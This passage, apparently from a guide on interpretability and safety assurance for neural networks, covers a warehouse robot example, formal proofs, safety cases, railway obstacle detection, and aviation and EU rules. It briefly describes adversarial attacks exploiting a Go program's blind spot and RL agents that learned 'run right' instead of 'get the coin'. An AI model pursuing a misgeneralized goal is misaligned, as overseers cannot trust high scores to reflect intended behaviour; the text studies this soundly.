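A plausible explanation of a failure may still be wrong. One proposal was that the convolutional design leads the network to judge groups of stones by a local rule, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause, since a transformer without it has the same weakness. The transformer could still have learned a local rule of its own. They suspect that the cause is the training, in which the program plays only against itself. According to their summary, a hybrid of the two designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

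The defences did make attacks harder, and every fixed attacker was easy to defend against. But success against these rings did not show that the system could handle rings in general. A warehouse has no opponent looking for the robot's weaknesses, but the reviewer could create one in a simulator by having a second program control how a worker walks, dresses and carries things, and learn to cause collisions. Each collision would be a counterexample to a coverage claim and would give the reviewer a pair of scenes to compare inside the network.

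### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a convolutional network that had learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. They grouped the network's activations into a small number of features, labeled them, for example as "saw" or "coin", and measured how each one affected the network's choices. To test this account, they edited the weights so that the network could no longer respond to saws. It then ran into saws far more often, while its other abilities hardly changed. By the standards of the earlier sections, this is good evidence that the account of the saw feature was true.

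*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes agents trained on game levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still jumped skilfully over obstacles but often ran past it to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" had led to the same actions, so high scores could not show which goal the agents had learned.

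The later failure does not show that the 2020 study missed a serious fault. The two teams trained their agents separately, so the earlier agent might have behaved differently with a moved coin. Small differences in training can matter. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just a few percent of training levels made the problem much less common. Hilton and colleagues had also set out to explain how their agent processed what was on the screen, not what it would pursue in a changed game.

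A reviewer can label a feature correctly and still not know what the network will do. A "coin" feature that raises the expected reward could belong to an agent that seeks the coin, or to one that runs right and merely predicts a reward when a coin appears. Moving the coin would distinguish the two, but someone has to think of that test, and nothing in a list of features suggests it. Similarly, a reviewer may never suspect a shortcut that the training images don't reveal.

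An account that correctly predicts the network's output for every image may still not reveal the consequences of those outputs. A robot might stop for people exactly as the account describes, and so block a fire door whenever a crowd gathers there. No component would have failed, and a reviewer would need to know about the building to see the danger.

### Turning an account into a proof

An internal account can help someone prove mathematically how well a network performs. This answers much of the argument above, because a proof is valid only if it accounts for every channel.

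Formal verifiers usually work through a network layer by layer, calculating the range of values that each activation can take. For example, let every pixel under the vertical-edge kernel from the first section vary by up to 0.1. Six of the kernel's weights are 1 or −1, so its output can vary by 0.6 in either direction. Now suppose that the next layer subtracts the output one row down. A verifier that treats the two outputs as independent adds their ranges and concludes that the difference can vary by 1.2. But the two kernel positions share two rows of pixels, which cancel:

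$$o_1-o_2=(r_1+r_2+r_3)-(r_2+r_3+r_4)=r_1-r_4$$

Here $r_i$ is the right pixel minus the left pixel in row $i$, which can vary by 0.2, so the difference can vary by only 0.4. If altering the robot's command takes a change of 1, the better calculation proves that the command stays the same, but the cruder one does not. Both are valid, but knowing how the parts fit together makes the bound three times as tight.

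Jason Gross and colleagues applied this idea to whole networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all, without any understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses an account of the network in which attention selects the largest number and the rest of the network copies it to the output. The proof then has to show only that attention gives larger numbers enough extra weight, which covers many inputs at once.

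The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. If an account is wrong, the proof is still valid but guarantees less, because it must allow for the worst case in everything the account fails to explain. The reviewer therefore does not have to trust that the account is true or complete.

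Having to assume the worst is also the main difficulty with a proof. Suppose a network has 100 small leftover terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically total about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. With a margin of 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof cannot show this. Gross and colleagues found that such errors, which have no structure to exploit, build up from one part of the network to the next.

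The third study of group-operation networks used the same approach to check its own account. That account yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for just under half of the networks, while the two earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. Attempting a proof can therefore reveal that a convincing explanation is incomplete.

None of these networks is convolutional or recurrent, but the principle also applies to a recurrent layer, as the earlier one-unit memory shows. With no input, $h(t+1)=\tanh(2h(t)+x(t))$ has a stable point near 0.96, which suggests looking for a region that the hidden state cannot leave. If $h$ is at least 0.8 and the input is never below −0.3, the next state is at least $\tanh(1.3)$, or about 0.86. Because that is also above 0.8, the state stays above 0.8 at every later step. This proves that the unit keeps its memory over input sequences of any length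 that meet this condition, including ones that nobody has tested.

Doing this for the robot's ConvLSTM would be far harder. Its hidden state may have tens of thousands of numbers, and the region would have to hold for all of them together. A greyscale image of only 64×64 pixels has around $10^{9864}$ possible versions, which is too many to test. Someone also has to define mathematically which inputs the proof covers. "Every image within 10% of this one" is easy to define, but the reviewer cares about "every image that contains a person", which is not. A proof that ignores rounding may also not apply to the deployed network.

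Formal verification is therefore more promising for parts of the robot than for the whole. A reviewer could try to prove that the robot brakes at the next step whenever the vest channel is above 2 and the other channels stay within stated limits. The proof would cover every combination of activations within those limits, so it would rule out the flashing-light fault if the limits allowed $u$ to reach 5. It would not show that the vest channel responds to every person. To check that, the reviewer would still depend on images, and on someone having thought to include the visitor in the grey coat.

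## Writing the findings into a safety case

The reviewer of the warehouse robot now has a labelled channel, several ablations, a comparison between the robot's chip and a workstation, and a list of things nobody has tested. The person who approves the robot is unlikely to read all of it, and will instead read a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines as an auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety and security.

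### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "In this warehouse, by daylight, the robot stops for any person in its path." The argument divides this into smaller claims: the camera network detects people, a laser scanner detects obstacles that the camera misses, and the brakes stop the robot within the available distance. It must also include the reasons why these claims are enough together. Each smaller claim then needs evidence, such as trials, measurements or a proof.

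*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. It also warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared causes of failure. For example, if one splash of mud can cover both a robot's camera and its scanner, their test results are not independent reasons to trust the robot.

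An internal account can be used in several parts of the safety case. If the stop command depends on the vest channel, the list of hazards needs an entry for people without vests, and the test plan needs trials with them. The account can also refute part of the argument, as when an ablation contradicts an engineer's claim that the network recognises people by their shape. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater. Occasionally, a proof about one component supports a small claim directly. But an account should almost never be the only support for the main claim, because the main claim is about coverage.

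### What failure-free trials are worth

If the robot fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Running 3,000 trials without a failure puts an upper bound of about 0.001 on the failure rate. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.0016.

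The trials have to be independent, but consecutive video frames are not. Ten minutes of video of one worker in one aisle gives 3,000 frames but is closer to a single trial.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations that the trials came from. If one encounter in 10,000 is with a person lying on the floor, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random encounters include no such person. If the robot missed every person on the floor, the bound would still be correct, since the overall failure rate would be only 0.0001, but the robot would run over anyone who had collapsed. An internal account can help testers choose which situations to test. If the stop command depends on a channel for upright bodies, a few trials with a dummy on the floor will reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones.

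Trials alone cannot establish very low failure rates. To show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in ten million hours, a common kind of target in safety engineering, one robot would have to run for about 3,400 years without a failure. Formal proof is limited by network size. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that Reluplex, an early verifier, proved ten properties of the small networks in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with network size. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of formal verification at a few thousand units. That limit is probably about right for exact proofs, but too low for verifiers that accept looser bounds.

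### An example from the railways

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) worked out how a safety case could combine internal analysis with statistics. Their system, designed at the University of Bremen, detects obstacles for freight trains that run without staff on board. The hazard is that it reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, and the tolerable rate is once per ten million hours.

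To avoid relying on a single network, the design gives each detection module two channels, one using a convolutional network and the other using conventional image processing. A module reports a clear track only if both channels agree, and three such modules must then agree with one another. Everything after detection, including the braking logic, is conventional software that engineers can certify in the usual way.

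The network's internals come in when the team plans the tests. By analysing the trained layers, they sort images into classes that the network treats alike. Some classes contain only images of obstacles that the network misses. Random test images then show how often each class occurs, which gives a limit on the chance of a missed obstacle:

$$p_{\text{miss}}\le\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missed}}p_k+p_*+e$$

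Here $p_k$ is the chance that an image belongs to class $k$, $p_*$ is the chance that it belongs to a class nobody has found, and $e$ is a margin for sampling error. The team assumes the network misses every obstacle in the undiscovered classes. This is the most useful idea in the report, because it quantifies what the analysis has not covered. But $p_*$ does not account for fallen trees if no test image shows one.

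According to Peleska and colleagues, a miss probability of around 0.04 can be acceptable if the margin of error is around 0.001. That would allow the network to miss one obstacle in 25, since other channels would usually catch it. But this only works if the channels fail independently. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time. If half of the obstacles that one channel misses are also missed by the other, this rises to 2%, which is 12.5 times as many.

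To check whether the channels are independent, the team proposes to find the pixels that determined each channel's answer and test whether the two sets are statistically related. This is the weakest step, because two good detectors will both rely on the obstacle's pixels, so the sets will be related even if the detectors' errors are not. Two detectors could also use different pixels yet both miss a grey obstacle at dusk. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct, although it needs many test images of obstacles.

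Peleska and colleagues conclude that such trains can already be certified at speeds of up to 120 km/h. They calculated sample sizes from invented data, with ten types of obstacle and at most two on the track at once, because no public dataset of real railway obstacles existed. The report therefore shows how to build the argument, but no train has yet been certified using it.

### What the rules ask for

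Aviation engineers normally trace every requirement to a piece of design and then to code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that training breaks this trail. An account of the network's internals can restore a little of it, for example by connecting the requirement "stop for people" to particular channels.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper distinguishes two kinds of explanation by audience. Pilots and air traffic controllers need timely information about how the system reached a result. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need much more detail about how the model works internally.

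For the technical audience, the applicant should list who needs explanations and why, and document the methods used. The explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". The last of these is a claim about coverage. For convolutional networks, EASA names methods such as filter visualisation, maximally activating inputs and saliency maps, but none of these can establish such a claim. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change. It names no method for the memory of a recurrent layer.

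Besides explanations, the concept paper asks for systems that indicate their confidence, monitor whether their inputs are within the intended operating conditions, and record the results. EASA admits that understanding a model's inner workings may not always be possible and asks applicants to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. For now, it will not accept machine learning in functions at the two most critical assurance levels.

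These rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation law. The draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released for comment in June 2026, also covers systems that learn by trial and error and systems that operate without a person present. Issue 02 left both for later, although they include many camera-guided robots.

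For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. It covers machine learning in general without detailing specific methods such as deep networks, so it is unlikely to explain how to examine a ConvLSTM. It applies only to series-production road vehicles, so it does not cover the warehouse robot. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

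The EU AI Act covers many industries, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Until the standards are published, manufacturers cannot be sure how much evidence about a network's internals will be enough.

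As adopted in 2024, Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A company could fulfil this duty to explain outputs without anyone examining the mechanism. The warehouse robot might display "Person ahead, stopping", which would help the staff but would not reveal that the robot had responded to a vest. A diagram of the vest circuit would help an investigator after a collision but be useless to someone standing in the aisle. A safety case should state which of the two duties each explanation is meant to fulfil.

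### A record for each finding

A finding is easier to use in a safety case if the reviewer records it in a fixed form. The following record, the robot and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Channel 41 of the fourth convolutional layer |
| Claimed function | Responds to high-visibility vests, and the stop command depends on it |
| Tests passed | Holding the channel at its average for empty aisles cut the number of stops from 594 to 72 in 600 images. Doing the same to 20 other channels, one at a time, never cut it below 588. As predicted in advance, the robot stopped for vests on hangers (46 of 50) but not for empty hangers (1 of 50). |
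| Inputs covered | Daylight images from two warehouses, each showing one upright person in a vest, 2 to 8 metres away; the hangers were in the same aisles |
| Share of the network unexplained | 458 of 480 convolutional channels have no label, and nobody has studied the recurrent layer |
| Hardware and precision | Ablations in single precision on a workstation. The robot's own chip uses eight-bit numbers and gave the same command on 598 of the 600 images. |
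| Behavioural test that follows | 300 separately staged encounters with people in ordinary clothes; one failure to stop blocks approval |

The channel's response to hanging vests is evidence against the theory that it detects human shapes, but it might respond to any bright orange cloth. The claimed function is therefore provisional, and the record includes enough detail for the next reviewer to challenge it.

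The safety case should state what the unexplained share is a share of. Here, 95% of the convolutional channels have no label, but the labelled ones might account for most of the stop score on these images. Both figures would be useful, and a manufacturer who reports only the more flattering one is hiding relevant information. The two images on which the chip and the workstation disagreed are also worth examining, because differences between platforms tend to matter most for close decisions.

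The behavioural test is the most important field. Even if all 300 encounters go well, the failure rate for people in ordinary clothes could still be as high as 1%, which is far too high to approve the robot. But if the network does depend on vests, the test will probably produce a failure on the first day. The record should also state what would make it out of date, such as retraining, a new camera or a different conversion tool.

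The wording of the finding matters as much as the record, since many readers will see only one sentence of it. Here are three versions:

- Too strong: "The robot recognises people by their vests and will stop for anyone who wears one."
- Too weak: "Some channels may play a role in the robot's response to people."
- Supported: "In 600 daylight images of one upright person in a vest, suppressing channel 41 cut the stop rate from 99% to 12%. The robot may therefore fail to stop for people without vests, which nobody has yet tested."

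The strong version treats an ablation result as a guarantee that the robot will stop for everyone in a vest, even though it failed to stop in six of the 600 images with nothing suppressed. The weak version is true of almost any network, so no result could contradict it and nobody would act on it. Reviewers often write sentences like this to sound careful, but it would do nothing to protect the visitor in the grey coat. The supported version gives the approver a reason to order a particular test.

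### How much access an auditor needs

An outside auditor may have only black-box access, which means sending inputs to the network and observing its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024). In the invented record, for example, an auditor without access to the activations could repeat the test with hangers but not the ablations, and would have to take the manufacturer's word for the effect of channel 41.

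*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and examines when an auditor needs more. It notes that black-box audits work for any type of model and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. It also claims that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the deployed network, on the robot's hardware, with the kinds of input it will receive in use.

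Some of the most serious faults in this field, such as KataGo's blind spot, were found without access to the network's weights. An auditor with only black-box access can therefore refute a safety claim, sometimes decisively. But that auditor cannot check an explanation of the network's internal workings that the manufacturer offers as evidence.

Manufacturers can reasonably object to giving more because of cost and confidentiality. Specialists needed months of work to understand a single family of curve detectors. A copy of the weights would let a competitor reuse the network and would help an attacker search for images that make it fail.

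Confidentiality is the easier objection to answer. The auditor can work on the manufacturer's premises, or send in a list of ablations and images and receive only the results. The manufacturer could cheat by running a different network, so the auditor should check that the tested network's outputs match those of a robot taken from the warehouse. Cost is harder to reduce, but the auditor only needs to repeat the tests that the safety case depends on, not understand the whole network.

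The AI Act already has a rule of this kind. When an outside body assesses a high-risk system, Annex VII, as adopted in 2024, gives that body access to the trained model and its parameters if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Aviation has not settled what audit access an authority needs. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA lists this as a question to discuss with applicants, and recommends more assurance work where people rely more on the system.

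The same principle could decide how much access the auditor gets. If the manufacturer's case rests on trials and an independent laser scanner, black-box access and the test records may be enough. If it includes the claim that the network recognises people by their shape, the auditor needs enough access to try to prove that claim wrong.
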